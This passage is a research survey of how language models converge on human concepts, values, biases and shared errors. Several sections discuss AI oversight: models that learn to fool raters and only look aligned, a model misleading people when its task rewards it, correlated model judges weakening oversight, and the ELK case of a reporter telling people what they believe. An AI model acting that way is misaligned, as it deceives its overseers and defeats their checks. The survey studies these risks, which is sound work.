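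Du and colleagues suggest that the resemblance goes beyond patterns in the data, since ChatGPT-3.5 worked from text while people looked at pictures. But the text was written by people, who sort the world into food, animals and vehicles, so the data explanation predicts the same result. The dimensions probably have different origins. Animals share anatomy and ancestry regardless of who observes them, which makes "animal" a good candidate for a concept determined by reality. "Food" depends on what humans can digest, and "headwear", a dimension that the models had and people lacked, depends on custom.

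### What text leaves out of a concept

The missing colours fit a wider pattern. *Large language models without grounding recover non-sensorimotor but not sensorimotor features* (Xu, Peng and colleagues) compared models with people on about 4,442 concepts. Models trained only on text matched people on features unrelated to the senses or movement, but not on sensory and movement-related features. *Revealing emergent human-like conceptual representations from language prediction* (2025) used the internal representations of Llama 3 70B to predict people's odd-one-out choices. The predictions fell short of 68% accuracy, the highest any method could reach given how often people disagree, and the model diverged from people on visual features.

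Both explanations can account for these gaps. A learner can't discover how a lemon tastes from data that barely describes it, whether its concepts reflect quirks of the data or the world the data describes. When Du and colleagues replaced their general descriptions with descriptions of the particular photographs, the language model agreed with people more often. So at least part of the difference between the model and people came from the descriptions the model was given.

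Human judgments also combine both sources. *Representations in vision and language converge in a shared, multidimensional space* (2025) found that people's similarity judgments of pictures largely agreed with their similarity judgments of descriptions. Models that combined vision and language matched the picture judgments better than language-only models did, while both kinds of model matched the description judgments equally well. The paper attributes the agreement between people's judgments to the structure of the physical world. That is plausible, but the participants were all humans who had spent years seeing and talking about such scenes.

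Models trained mainly on images provide a partial check. Mahner and colleagues found that the features that appeared in the most vision models also best predicted people's odd-one-out choices. Some of those models had learned without labels, but all had learned from photographs that people took.

### Colour words and coloured pixels

Colour is a cleaner case because physicists can measure light without relying on human judgement. The colour experiment behind the platonic representation hypothesis, described earlier, roughly recovered the human map of colours from both pixels and words. The pixel version used 300,000 pairs of pixels no more than four pixels apart, and placed colours close together if they occurred together more often than by chance.

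The pixel map probably comes largely from the world. Surfaces are continuous and shadows fall across them gradually, so red pixels usually lie beside slightly darker or lighter red ones. A camera would record this on any planet with smooth objects. The exact distances between colours are less universal, because the camera's sensors imitate human eyes.

A text-only model can learn about colours only from how people use words. Abdou and colleagues found that such models capture parts of the human colour map, as summarized in *Beyond Color Geometry* (2026). The models matched the map better for warm colours than for cool ones, partly because of how people use colour words, for example in set phrases. The physics of light gives no obvious reason for this difference, so here the models seem to have learned human habits of speech as well as human perception.

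*Beyond Color Geometry* also describes two comparisons with vision models. Akbarinia gave networks an odd-one-out task with coloured chips. Networks trained only on images accounted for about 80% of the human pattern, and networks trained on images and text accounted for the rest. Wickramanayaka and Oizumi compared 16 networks with people's judgments of how similar colours look, and CLIP, which learned from captioned images, came closest. Networks therefore seem able to learn most of the human arrangement of colours from images alone, and captions help with the finer divisions.

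### Brain recordings

Researchers usually compare a language model with a brain by giving both the same story. They record a listener's brain activity with fMRI, which tracks blood flow, and fit a linear map from the model's vectors to that activity. The map's accuracy is the model's brain score. *Brain-Language Model Alignment* (López-Cardona, Idesis and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 25 fMRI studies, 22 of which used this approach, and concluded that models and brains may share abstract structure.

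The evidence on scale is mixed. One group found that brain scores, which measure how well a linear map from a model's vectors predicts brain activity, rise with the logarithm of model size. But longer vectors give the linear map more numbers to work with, which can raise the score even if the model has learned nothing. When Lin and colleagues compared trained models with untrained ones that had vectors of the same length, the advantage of larger models shrank or reversed. Hosseini and colleagues found that models trained on 100 million words, roughly what a child hears, scored almost as well as models trained on billions. If brain scores level off that early, models that keep growing more similar to each other after that point can't be steadily approaching the human brain.

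*Where Should Language Sit in a Multimodal Model?* (2026) calls language models the best available models of the brain's language network, the regions that specialize in processing language, but adds that this network is not the whole mind. Similarity between language models and this network is also weak evidence about the world, because both process language that people made.

Regions outside the language network are more informative. Ramidi and Scharp describe a study in which Ryskina and colleagues found three areas that respond consistently to a concept whether people see it as a sentence, a word cloud or a picture. Language models matched the activity there, even in areas that respond weakly to language. According to Freie Universität Berlin's *“Nature Machine Intelligence” Study* (2025), Adrien Doerig and colleagues showed that language models can predict how the brain responds to images.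 In the comparison by Du and colleagues, ChatGPT-3.5's dimensions matched brain activity about 60% as well as the human dimensions by one method and 90% as well by another. Gemini's dimensions matched it better by both methods.

Ramidi and Scharp also report that human and macaque brains arranged 92 pictures of objects in similar ways. Macaques don't read, so text can't be the source of what the two species share. Language models also resemble human brains, but this doesn't show that they have found the same structure as macaques. If A has a correlation of 0.5 with B, and B has a correlation of 0.5 with C, the correlation between A and C can be anywhere from −0.5 to 1. Researchers would have to compare language models with macaques directly, preferably on pictures for which people's language and macaques' vision suggest different groupings.

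### Representing, predicting and acting on values

A car salesman may understand that a customer dreads debt. He may predict that she will turn down a loan if he states the total cost, so he mentions only the monthly payment. He understands her values and predicts her choices accurately, but he acts on his own wish for a commission.

A model can also represent, predict or act on a value without doing all three. It represents a value if a simple method, such as a probe, can read that information from its internal vectors. It predicts a value if its answers match what people would choose or approve of. It acts on a value if its own choices promote what people care about, including when nobody has asked it to and when another choice would get a higher score. The comparisons of concepts give evidence about whether a model represents and predicts values, but alignment requires that it act on them.

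Convergence on reality would give a model knowledge of human values only as facts about people, like the fact that magpies defend their nests. This knowledge would be as useful to a manipulative system as to a helpful one.

### From a model of values to an aligned system

*Alignment By Default* describes how a system might go from representing human values to acting on them. Wentworth begins with a simulation of every molecule in a group of people. It would predict everything they do, so it must contain their values somewhere, but nobody could point to them. The same is true of trees in a simulation of a forest. Real neural networks, however, often represent trees simply, for example as a single direction in their vectors. Wentworth attributes this to "tree" being a natural abstraction, a kind of summary that a network with limited capacity needs to predict well. If human values are a property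 of people much as branching patterns are a property of trees, networks may represent them simply too. The essay puts the chance of this at about 70%.

Then developers train the network further on data about what people want, such as ratings of its answers. Ratings reflect people's values imperfectly, because raters make mistakes and can be fooled. But the network already contains a model of those values, and using it may be the easiest way to score well. Wentworth gives this second step a 10–20% chance of success if the first succeeds. Multiplying the probabilities of the two steps gives 7–14%, which is the basis for the essay's overall estimate of about 10%.

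The second step is the weak one, because the network could also learn to predict the raters' choices. Suppose raters compare pairs of medical answers and are too easily impressed by confidence. In 100 of 1,000 comparisons, the more confident answer is less helpful, and the raters choose it in 70 of those. A network that predicts the raters matches their choice in 70 of these 100 cases, while one that picks the answer that better helps patients matches it in 30. Training on all 1,000 comparisons would favour the first network, but 20 comparisons would include only about two such cases, too few to tell the networks apart.

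Wentworth's plan needs data good enough for the network to learn human values but too poor for it to learn how the raters err, and Wentworth concedes that such data may not exist. Progress in AI makes this harder, since a model that understands people well also understands raters well. Wentworth thinks the most likely failure is a system that looks aligned because training rewarded it for looking aligned.

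Wentworth has since separated human values from the things people care about, such as children, health and freedom. He is now more confident that those things are natural abstractions, but has become less sure about the values themselves, partly because they differ so much between cultures. This lends credibility to the more modest claim that a strong model very probably has the concepts a person needs to say what they want, though whether it will do what they want depends on its training.

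### Whether values themselves could converge

So far "learning human values" has meant learning facts about people. Some philosophers think there is more to learn. Moral realists hold that some moral claims are true whatever anyone thinks of them. If they are right, a capable enough learner might discover that cruelty is wrong, as it might discover a theorem, and models trained on quite different data could agree about it. Anti-realists deny that there are such facts. On their view, models will share values only if something gives them the same ones, such as human text, similar training or a common need to cooperate. (Some anti-realists expect any agent that reasons consistently to end up with certain values, so they could also predict some convergence.)

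Agreement among today's models can't settle this, because they all learned from people who already had moral opinions. In *Evolutionary debunking and value alignment*, Dale and Saad discuss a further difficulty raised by evolutionary debunking arguments, which claim that natural selection shaped some of our values in a way that undermines them. For example, people may favour their relatives over strangers because doing so spread their ancestors' genes, whether or not it is right. A model that learned this preference from human text would repeat it, and its agreement with us would not be evidence that the preference is right. Dale and Saad argue that, on a wide range of views about what morality is, anyone trying to align AI has to deal with such arguments. They also point out that humanity's moral record is poor enough to make alignment with human preferences dangerous in itself.

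Realism wouldn't guarantee a safe AI either. Some realists think that anyone who sincerely judges an act to be wrong is at least somewhat motivated to avoid it. Others think a person can recognize a moral truth and be unmoved by it. If they are right, a model presumably could too.

### Preferences that become more alike with scale

The best-known evidence that models converge on values comes from Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*. They wrote 500 short descriptions of outcomes, such as "You receive a pet parrot", and repeatedly asked 23 language models which of two they would prefer. They asked each question in both orders. Then they fitted a utility to every outcome, with a mean $\mu$ and a variance $\sigma^2$. To predict a choice between $x$ and $y$, they divided the gap between the two means by the combined spread:

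$$z=\frac{\mu_x-\mu_y}{\sqrt{\sigma_x^2+\sigma_y^2}}$$

The model's chance of choosing $x$ is the share of a standard normal distribution that lies below $z$. If two outcomes have means of 1.0 and 0.2 and each have a variance of 0.5, the model should choose the first about 79% of the time.

The utilities fitted the choices of larger models better. Circular preferences, such as choosing tea over coffee, coffee over milk and milk over tea, fell below 1% of the tested triples in the largest models. Linear probes could also read the utilities from the models' internal vectors. More capable models had more similar utilities. Mazeika and colleagues suspect that this similarity comes from overlapping training text, which would make it data-determined.

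Part of the trend could come from less noisy measurement. If two weak models have the same underlying preferences but half of the variation in their measured utilities is noise, those utilities would have a correlation of about 0.5. If only a tenth were noise, the correlation would be about 0.9. Stronger models answer more consistently, so their utilities would look more alike even if the underlying preferences had always been the same. Companies also train their assistants in similar ways, so repeating the comparison with base models, which haven't had that training, would help separate the effects of shared text from those of shared training methods.

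The models didn't converge on values that most people would endorse. In GPT-4o's fitted utilities, one life in Japan was worth roughly ten in the United States. If asked directly, the model may deny valuing some nationalities above others.

*Randomness, Not Representation* (Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) reports that the main findings of *Utility Engineering* do not replicate when a model is allowed to answer that it is indifferent. Asking each question with the options in both orders removes some false preferences, because a model that always answers "A" will then appear evenly split. But a model with no real preference may still lean consistently toward one outcome when it has to choose, and that lean would appear in the fitted utilities as a value.

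A model can rank outcomes consistently and still give inconsistent answers about how much better one is than another. Ford, Bahk and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-Derived Preference Judgments Are Not Self-Consistent*, asked models how much a person would pay for various things. If the person would pay $30 for a lamp and $20 for a mug, a payment of $10 should make up for swapping the lamp for the mug. The models' answers broke rules like this one often enough that no single utility function could describe them faithfully.

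### Whose values the text contains

If models get their values from data, it matters who wrote the data. Suppose 80% of the text about care for the elderly comes from a country where 70% of people approve of nursing homes, and the rest from a country where 20% do. A model that learned only the overall rate would estimate 60%, which is 10 points too low for the first country and 40 too high for the second. A better model would learn both rates and use whichever suited the question.

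Models have often failed to reproduce the differences between countries' values. *An Evaluation of Cultural Value Alignment in LLM* (2025) compared the answers models gave on behalf of many countries with those countries' survey scores on six cultural dimensions, such as individualism. The models' answers were similar for all countries and near the middle of nearly every scale, while the survey scores differed markedly. Models usually did better when questioned in the country's own language.

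Khan and colleagues doubt that surveys can measure a model's culture. They gave five leading models of the time, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, 180 opinion questions that people in 15 countries had answered. They reversed the order of the answer options, or asked for a number instead of words. These changes often shifted the answers by more than the typical difference between countries, which was 0.114 on a scale from 0 to 1. A model's agreement with a country on some cultural dimensions was also a poor predictor of its agreement on others. Instructing a model to answer as a person from a certain country had erratic effects.

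*LLMs Contain Multitudes* (2026) reviews further evidence that models' answers depend on the language of the prompt, the order of the questions and the format of the reply. It also describes a study where ChatGPT consistently favoured the Global North when comparing countries, cities and neighbourhoods. That finding is hard to reconcile with the low value for American lives implied by GPT-4o's choices. Perhaps each result reflects how people write about a particular kind of question, rather than a general attitude to countries.

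### Whether a preference changes what a model does

Zhou and Ackerman (2026), in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, tested whether models act on their preferences. They fitted utilities for seven models, including GPT-5.4 mini and DeepSeek V3.2. The utilities predicted 94% of new choices, so by this measure the preferences were coherent. They then asked the models to write essays, grant abstracts and incident reports, and to translate from Chinese. They told the models that if the work won a competition, a sponsor would fund a certain outcome, which the model had ranked either high or low. Other models judged pairs of texts without being told which outcome each text was written for.

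| What differed between the two prompts | How often the first text won |
|---|---|
| Outcome the model ranked high, versus one it ranked low | 51% |
| Strong appeal for effort, versus none | 77% |
| "World-class" writer, versus "skilled" writer | 61% |
| Harmful outcome, versus no outcome | 41% |

The models did not write detectably better for outcomes they had preferred in forced choices, although they clearly could write better when urged to. Zhou and Ackerman conclude that coherent choices are not evidence of motives that operate elsewhere. This result is limited, because a conscientious professional might also do equally good work for any sponsor. But the models did worse work for harmful causes, which the researchers had selected because training had probably taught models to avoid them.

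Other comparisons find a similar gap. *Can Revealed Preferences Clarify LLM Alignment and Steering?* (2026) had models choose between actions with uncertain results. Preferences inferred from those choices described the models' actions much better than the models' stated preferences did. *Superficial Beliefs in LLM Decision-Making* (2026) cites two earlier studies that found substantial differences between the values models say they hold and the ones their decisions imply. But Zhou and Ackerman mention work by Slama and colleagues in which models' preferences did predict their advice about donations and which requests they refused.

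These findings are partly reassuring, because a disturbing ranking of nationalities may never affect what a model does. They are also a reason not to rely on a good ranking, because a model that reliably says it prefers honesty could still mislead someone when its task rewards doing so.

### Before and after post-training

Binz and colleagues found that base models predict people's behaviour in psychology experiments better than assistants, which are base models that have gone through post-training. But a base model mostly continues whatever text it receives, kind or cruel, and developers use post-training to make it behave well. An assistant could therefore act more in line with human values than its base model while being worse at predicting what people choose.

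It might be easier to teach values to a model whose representations are already human-like, but there is little direct evidence. López-Cardona and colleagues describe an experiment by Meek and colleagues, who trained small language models further on moral judgments or on brain recordings. Neither kind of training consistently made the models more brain-like or better at the moral tasks. The effect of general instruction training on brain scores is also unclear. One group found an average improvement of 6% across 25 models, and another found no significant benefit once it compared models of the same size. *Where Should Language Sit in a Multimodal Model?* reports that steering models along directions they share with brain recordings raised reasoning accuracy by up to 13 points, but nobody seems to have shown a similar gain for values.

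Mazeika and colleagues tried to replace a model's values directly. They simulated a citizens' assembly using profiles based on US census data, then trained a model to match the assembly's preferences. The model's political bias fell, including on questions outside the training set. A model's preferences therefore depend partly on what developers choose to reward, even when its knowledge of the world barely changes.

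Training a model on one value can also change others. *Predicting Alignment Generalization with Value Representations* (2026) trained several models on single values and measured how their tendency to follow many other values changed. To predict these side effects, it recorded each model's internal vectors while the model applied different values. Values with similar vectors tended to change together. The paper reports preliminary evidence that this arrangement of values is similar across models, and maps 266 values that came up in real conversations. If the finding holds, developers could use one model to predict how training another for obedience, for example, would affect its honesty. They could also still train two models with the same arrangement of values to hold opposite ones.

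## Shared errors and biases in models trained on internet text

Text can teach a model true regularities, like the fact that most nurses are women. It can also teach widespread false beliefs, like the myth that people use only a tenth of their brains. Even text with no false sentences can give a slanted picture, as when writers mention black sheep far more often than white ones. Learning all of these helps a model predict text, because they all affect what people write.

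Mistakes are therefore useful evidence about why models converge. Two models that both give the right answer may have read the same documents, or they may have learned about the same world from different ones. When they give the same wrong answer, the world is a less likely source of their agreement. If data determines convergence, models should share the errors in human writing. If reality determines it, shared errors should become rarer as models improve, and those that remain should have little in common. (Some shared errors have duller causes. A badly worded question can mislead any reader, and sometimes the answer key is wrong.)

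### Prejudice and statistics in the same vectors

Researchers found inherited bias several years before today's chatbots appeared. In *Semantics derived automatically from language corpora contain human-like biases* (2017), Caliskan, Bryson and Narayanan studied word vectors, an older technique that gives each word a single fixed vector based on the words that occur near it. Their vectors came from a huge collection of web pages. To measure the associations of a word $w$, they compared its average similarity to two sets of words, $A$ and $B$:

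$$s(w)=\operatorname{mean}_{a\in A}\cos(w,a)-\operatorname{mean}_{b\in B}\cos(w,b)$$

Here $\cos$ is the inner product of two vectors after scaling both to length 1. With pleasant words as $A$ and unpleasant words as $B$, flowers scored higher than insects. Names common among white Americans also scored higher than names common among Black Americans, which matches a prejudice that psychologists had measured in people. With female words as $A$ and male words as $B$, the scores of 50 occupations had a correlation of about 0.9 with the share of each occupation's workers in the United States who were women.

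Caliskan and colleagues used the same method to find a prejudice and an employment statistic in the same vectors. Nothing in the vectors distinguishes one from the other. The researchers could tell that the occupation scores were accurate only because they had government figures to compare them with.

### Accurate models of inaccurate text

Huh and colleagues expect larger models to make fewer false statements, provided that the training data records the world in enough detail and variety. They make a more modest prediction about bias, which is that larger models will match the biases in their data instead of amplifying them.

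Suppose that 75% of a country's surgeons are men, but men make up 85% of the surgeons in its novels and news stories. A small model that has learned little more than the stereotype might estimate 95%. A larger one would settle at 85%. The gap between estimate and text falls from 10 points to zero, while the gap between estimate and reality falls from 20 points to 10. The larger model is less biased than the small one, but it has converged on the share of male surgeons in the text.

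A model's answers may be more biased than its internal estimate. Suppose 85% of surgeons in the training text are men, and the model estimates this share correctly. If it always picks the most likely word, it will make every surgeon in its stories a man. A test that looks only at the stories would show that the model amplifies bias, even though its internal estimate matches the text.

False beliefs may be easier to correct than a slanted selection of facts. Many web pages repeat the claim that people use only a tenth of their brains, but many others call it a myth, so the training text also contains the correction. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) notes that base models can reproduce factual errors from their training text, and cites evidence that post-training reduces common misconceptions and conspiracy theories. In a slanted selection, each sentence is true, so there is no false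 claim to rebut, and a reward for factual accuracy doesn't penalize the slant.

*The Digital Afterlife of Empires* (2026) tested for this kind of bias in what models have learned about 300 writing systems. It asked models from four competing families the same questions and collected 12,000 answers. All four families reported some features of scripts too often and others too rarely, and their errors were nearly the same in direction and size. The paper attributes these errors to the web text that all four learned from. That is the most likely source, but the companies also use similar post-training, and one company's model may have been trained on text generated by another's.

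### How often models make the same mistake

In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) analyzed the published answers of 71 models to 14,042 multiple-choice questions on Stanford's Helm leaderboard, and of 349 models to 12,032 questions on a Hugging Face leaderboard. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong option 60% of the time on Helm and 42% of the time on Hugging Face. If they had picked wrong options at random, they would have matched 33% and 13% of the time. Models from the same company or with the same base architecture shared more errors. Even after Kim and colleagues controlled for company and architecture, pairs of more accurate models agreed more on their mistakes.

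The random baseline makes the overlap look more surprising than it is, because test writers include tempting wrong options and people who miss a question tend to choose the same one. This could also explain part of the trend with accuracy. As models improve, they get the straightforward questions right, so a growing share of the questions they still miss are misleading or have a wrong answer key. Agreement on errors could then rise even between models that have nothing in common.

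*LLMs and the Madness of Crowds* (2024) found 160 questions, out of more than 12,000, that all 37 of its models got wrong. If the models had picked at random among the nine wrong options, about 23% of them would have chosen the most popular one. The actual share ranged from about that level to 100%. Where all 37 models chose the same option, the answer key may be wrong.

Some of the models may also be near-copies of one another. Kim and colleagues found that Google's text-unicorn and Writer's Palmyra X V3 chose the same wrong answer on 99.87% of the questions they both missed, although the researchers knew of no public connection between the two.

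The multiple-choice format can create patterns in models' errors. Ali (2026), in *Where Cross-Question Structure in LLM Errors Comes From*, looked at which questions 24 models tended to get right or wrong together. Apart from overall skill, the largest pattern was a preference for certain answer letters. When Ali rotated the options, the pattern followed the letter. It depended on a single small model, Llama-3.2-1B, and only a smaller pattern remained without that model. This doesn't overturn Kim and colleagues' result, because Ali measured something different, but it is a reason to look for shared errors in other formats too.

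Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, gave 67 models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8, free-response mathematics problems. All 67 failed on the same 17 of 330 problems, or 5.2%. A statistical model based on how often pairs of models fail together predicted that all of them would fail on only about 2%. Models that fail on the same problem don't necessarily give the same wrong answer, and some problems are simply hard.

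Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, tried to remove the agreement that comes from accuracy alone. Their score compares the observed agreement $c_{\text{obs}}$ with the agreement $c_{\text{exp}}$ that two unrelated models of the same accuracy would reach:

$$\kappa=\frac{c_{\text{obs}}-c_{\text{exp}}}{1-c_{\text{exp}}}$$

Suppose two models each answer 80% of four-option questions correctly. By chance, both would be right on 64% of the questions and would give the same wrong answer on another 1.3% (0.2 × 0.2 ÷ 3), so $c_{\text{exp}}$ is about 0.65. If they actually agree on 85% of the questions, $\kappa$ is about 0.57. The full version uses the probability each model gives every option. Goel and colleagues found that $\kappa$ rises as models become more capable. Like Kim and colleagues, they assume that a model that errs is equally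 likely to pick any of the wrong options, so the misleading questions may account for part of this rise too.

### Shared beliefs and shared confusion

Similarity scores between models' internal vectors don't reliably identify shared false beliefs. *Convergence Without Understanding* measured one such score, CKA, between pairs of models and found that it was higher on problems both models got wrong (0.959) than on problems both got right (0.897). Some of the problems came from TruthfulQA, which tests common misconceptions, but the higher score doesn't show that the models share those misconceptions.

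Shared false beliefs are unlikely to explain the similarity, because the same paper found that pairs of models that gave different answers had more similar vectors (0.951) than pairs that gave the same answer (0.906). The paper also found that models spread their attention more widely over the text of hard problems. The vectors for these problems may therefore be alike because they contain little about what makes each problem different, as with the materials models that agreed about molecules they handled poorly. In mathematics, by contrast, models were more alike on the problems they could solve.

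Forecasts avoid the problem of faulty answer keys because they can be checked against what happened. Spiro (2026), in *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, asked GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro to estimate the probability of 568 events whose outcomes were already known. The average correlation between two models' errors was 0.77. All three overestimated how often the events would happen, by an average of 7 to 14 percentage points.

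The correlation is weaker evidence of a common bias than it looks, because both models' errors include the same outcome. Spiro defined an error as the forecast minus the outcome, which is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Two forecasters who gave every event a probability near 50%, with small unrelated variations, would therefore have an error correlation close to 1 without sharing any beliefs. The tendency to overestimate is better evidence.

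Spiro also compared errors by topic and found that the models' errors had a correlation of 0.87 with those human forecasters made before ChatGPT. Spiro concludes that the models inherited human biases from their training text. But the comparison has only five topics, so the correlation could easily be a coincidence.

### The same answers to open questions

Models also give similar answers when there is no right answer. In *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) gave models 100 open-ended requests from real users and collected 50 answers to each. They turned the answers into vectors and found that the average similarity between two models' answers was between 0.71 and 0.82. When asked to describe a range of iPhone cases, DeepSeek-V3 and GPT-4o both wrote "Elevate your iPhone with our". When the researchers asked 25 models for a metaphor about time, most compared it to a river,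 and a smaller group compared it to a weaver.

In *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026) object that Jiang and colleagues compared these scores only with scores for answers to unrelated requests. Any two descriptions of phone cases will be more alike than a description of phone cases and a metaphor. Schaeffer and colleagues instead used pairs of answers that expressed different ideas in response to the same request. Between 20% and 32% of those pairs had a similarity above 0.8, the level that Jiang and colleagues treated as a sign of convergence. Jiang and colleagues' own pairs passed that level two to three times as often, so some of the effect remains. Nobody has compared the models with people answering the same requests, which would show how much of the effect is specific to AI.

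Schaeffer and colleagues repeated the metaphor test on 15 newer models and found rivers in 80.5% of 750 answers. Weavers appeared in only 13.6%, and many less common comparisons made up the rest. Time was one of the least varied of the 12 topics they tried. Changing the prompt reliably made the answers more varied, so models can produce the alternatives, though they seldom do by default.

Models' shared preference for describing time as a river is interesting for the same reason as a shared error, although it isn't one. Nothing in physics makes a river a better metaphor for time than a thief, so convergence on reality gives us no reason to expect models to agree on the river.

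### Where the sameness comes from

The obvious source of shared errors and biases is the human text that models learn from first. Companies also use similar post-training, and many models learn partly from text that other models wrote. Fortier, Chen and West (2026) tried to find the stage of training at which models' answers become similar in *Is Convergence Inevitable?*. In two open model families, answers to the same request were already very similar after the first stage of post-training, in which a model imitates example answers. Later stages, which reward preferred or correct answers, made them only slightly more similar.

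Fortier and colleagues then looked for the same effect in base models. When they began a sentence about time and let Llama 3.1 8B finish it, the model compared time to things as varied as a rubber band and a worm. When they put the words "Sure! Happy to help." in front, 87% of its metaphors compared time to a river. With the same words in front, the base models of OLMo 3 and Qwen3 compared time to a thief in 85% and 76% of their metaphors, respectively. All three models most often compared doubt to a shadow and language to a bridge.

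In another experiment, Fortier and colleagues tested whether the example answers could introduce a preference. They trained Llama's base model on about a thousand examples, including one that compared time to a sandwich. The model still compared time to a river 48% of the time and never to a sandwich. It adopted the sandwich comparison only after the researchers had repeated that example five to seven times. An example that matched an existing preference made that preference much stronger.

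These results suggest that models learn their preferences mainly from pretraining text, and that post-training elicits them. But an early analysis by Fortier and colleagues found that a metaphor's frequency in that text doesn't by itself predict whether a model will prefer it. For some topics, the preferred metaphor also changed between stages of training. So human text may supply the candidate metaphors, while later training helps select among them.

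*The Alignment Tax* (2026) attributes more of the loss of variety to post-training. It sorted ten answers to each of 200 questions into groups. Answers from the base version of Qwen3-14B fell into 9.3 groups per question on average, compared with 3.6 for the post-trained version. Post-trained models from the Llama and Mistral families averaged 7.3 and 7.9, so the loss depends heavily on the training recipe. These findings are compatible with Fortier and colleagues' results, since post-training can amplify a preference it didn't create.

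Much less is known about the effects of models learning from one another's text. Jiang and colleagues mention it as a possible cause, along with shared data pipelines, but companies reveal too little about their training for outsiders to check. Researchers could train one base model only on text from before late 2022, when the web contained little chatbot writing, and an otherwise identical one on later text. If the second model's mistakes and common phrases were much closer to those of today's chatbots than the first model's were, that would suggest it had picked them up from chatbot text.

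There are also influences outside the training data. Huh and colleagues note that AI researchers often aim for systems that imitate human reasoning, and that some designs succeed because they suit the available computer chips. Both could make models more alike even if other kinds of intelligence are possible. Shared tasks can have the same effect, and Li and colleagues warn that similar representations could lead to the same errors and biases across models. Released models share data, tasks and design, so surveys of them can't show how much each contributes.

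### How many opinions a panel of models is worth

Shared errors do most harm when someone treats the outputs of several models as independent opinions. Kim and colleagues simulated companies that each used a language model to rank applicants for the same job and interviewed the top quarter. With 20 companies using randomly chosen models, about 20% of applicants got no interview anywhere. If the rankings had been unrelated, the figure would have been 0.3% ($0.75^{20}$). Some of these applicants were probably a poor fit, and any competent recruiter would have rejected them. But an applicant whom the models underrate can't escape the error by applying elsewhere.

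AI developers face the same problem when they use models to check one another's work. Suppose $n$ judges score an answer, each judge's error has variance $\sigma^2$, and every pair of errors has correlation $r$. The variance of the average error is

$$\frac{\sigma^2}{n}\big(1+(n-1)r\big)$$

With independent judges it would be $\sigma^2/n$. The panel is therefore only as reliable as a smaller number of independent judges:

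$$n_{\text{eff}}=\frac{n}{1+(n-1)r}$$

Ten judges with a correlation of 0.6 count as $10/6.4$, or about 1.6, independent judges. Adding more hardly helps, because $n_{\text{eff}}$ cannot exceed $1/r$, which is about 1.67 at this correlation.

*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) applied the formula to nine models from seven families, including Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. The models judged whether one sentence followed from another, contradicted it or did neither. Their errors had an average correlation of 0.39, so the nine were equivalent to about 2.2 independent judges. The majority vote was right 72.0% of the time, compared with 71.8% for the best single model. When all nine agreed, they were wrong 9% of the time. Asking them to reason step by step made their errors more alike.

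An "error" in this test meant disagreeing with the majority of 100 people, and Kohli deliberately included many items on which people disagree, so the models may sometimes have given the better answer. But the nine judges also counted as only about two independent judges in another test, where they chose the better of two answers and the correct choice was less open to dispute. Kohli estimated that ten people would count as between four and six. For that estimate, Kohli drew answers at random from everyone who responded, so it doesn't account for errors shared by people of the same background.

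Chen proves that correlations between pairs of judges don't determine how often all the judges on a panel are wrong together. For example, three judges might each be wrong half the time, with the first two erring independently. If the third is wrong exactly when the first two are both right or both wrong, all three are wrong together a quarter of the time. If the third is instead wrong exactly when only one of the first two is wrong, the three are never all wrong together. The errors of every pair are uncorrelated in both cases, so the formula counts three independent judges in both.

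It also describes only errors that vary from one item to the next. If every judge overrates long answers by five points, their average score for those answers is five points too high, however many judges there are. Training on slanted text could give all the judges this kind of bias.

Goel and colleagues had nine models mark the written answers of 39 others without an answer key. The judges also gave higher marks to models whose mistakes resembled their own, even after controlling for accuracy. For example, Qwen2.5-72B accepted 71% of the answers from its smaller relative Qwen2.5-7B and 67% of those from Llama-3.1-70B, although the Llama model scored higher on a multiple-choice version of the questions (51% against 41%).

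### Accuracy, diversity and contradictions

Choosing judges from different companies seems an obvious remedy. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, worked out how much it helps. If two judges wrongly accept false claims at rates $p_1$ and $p_2$, and their errors have correlation $\rho$, then the share of false claims that both accept is

$$p_1p_2+\rho\sqrt{p_1(1-p_1)\,p_2(1-p_2)}$$

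Suppose two judges each accept 20% of false claims and the correlation between their errors, $\rho$, is 0.3. They will both accept 8.8% of false claims, compared with 4% if their errors were independent. Halving the correlation lowers this to 6.4%, but halving each judge's error rate instead lowers it to 3.7%.

The experiments, on 15 open models with up to 405 billion parameters, are consistent with this. Gorbett and colleagues judged claims with truth probes, which are linear probes trained to distinguish true statements from false ones. With one type of probe, pairing models from different families reduced the error correlation from 0.36 to 0.26, but the share of false claims that both probes accepted fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%. With another type of probe, that share rose slightly.

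They also found a way to detect some shared errors without knowing the right answers. Two judges see the claims "Sixty-one is larger than seventy-two" and "Sixty-one is smaller than seventy-two" separately. The claims contradict each other, so if both judges accept both claims, they must share an error. But this method misses the error if both judges accept the false claim and reject the true one, because their answers are consistent. Widespread misconceptions are usually consistent in this way. For example, someone who believes that people use only a tenth of their brains will also deny that they use the whole brain.

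### What people would say and what the model has inferred

If a model has inferred the truth but reports something else, reading its internal vectors might help get around its human biases. In *Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2021), Paul Christiano, Ajeya Cotra and Mark Xu described the main obstacle, which is training something to report what the model has inferred. They imagine an AI that guards a diamond in a vault. A thief steals the diamond and puts a picture of it in front of the camera. People watching the screen still see a diamond, but the AI's internal model of the vault may include the theft.

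A natural way to train a reporter is on cases people understand, using their labels for whether the diamond is there. A reporter could fit those labels by looking up the diamond's position in the AI's model of the vault, or by working out what a person watching the screen would believe. Both methods give the same answers whenever people are right, so correct labels can't distinguish between them. If people were fooled by the picture in a few of the training cases, the second method fits the labels better.

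Truth probes have the same weakness. If the labellers share a misconception, a probe for what educated people believe will fit their labels better than a probe for truth. Checking against a second model wouldn't help if a probe trained on the same labels picked up human opinion there too. A direction that seems to track correctness can work in many models, as the transfer experiments found, and still track common belief instead.

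Probes trained without labels also have this problem. Farquhar and colleagues found in 2023 that such probes can learn any prominent feature that divides statements into two groups (cited in Gorbett and colleagues). When the text included the opinion of a character called Alice, a probe could learn to detect Alice's opinion.

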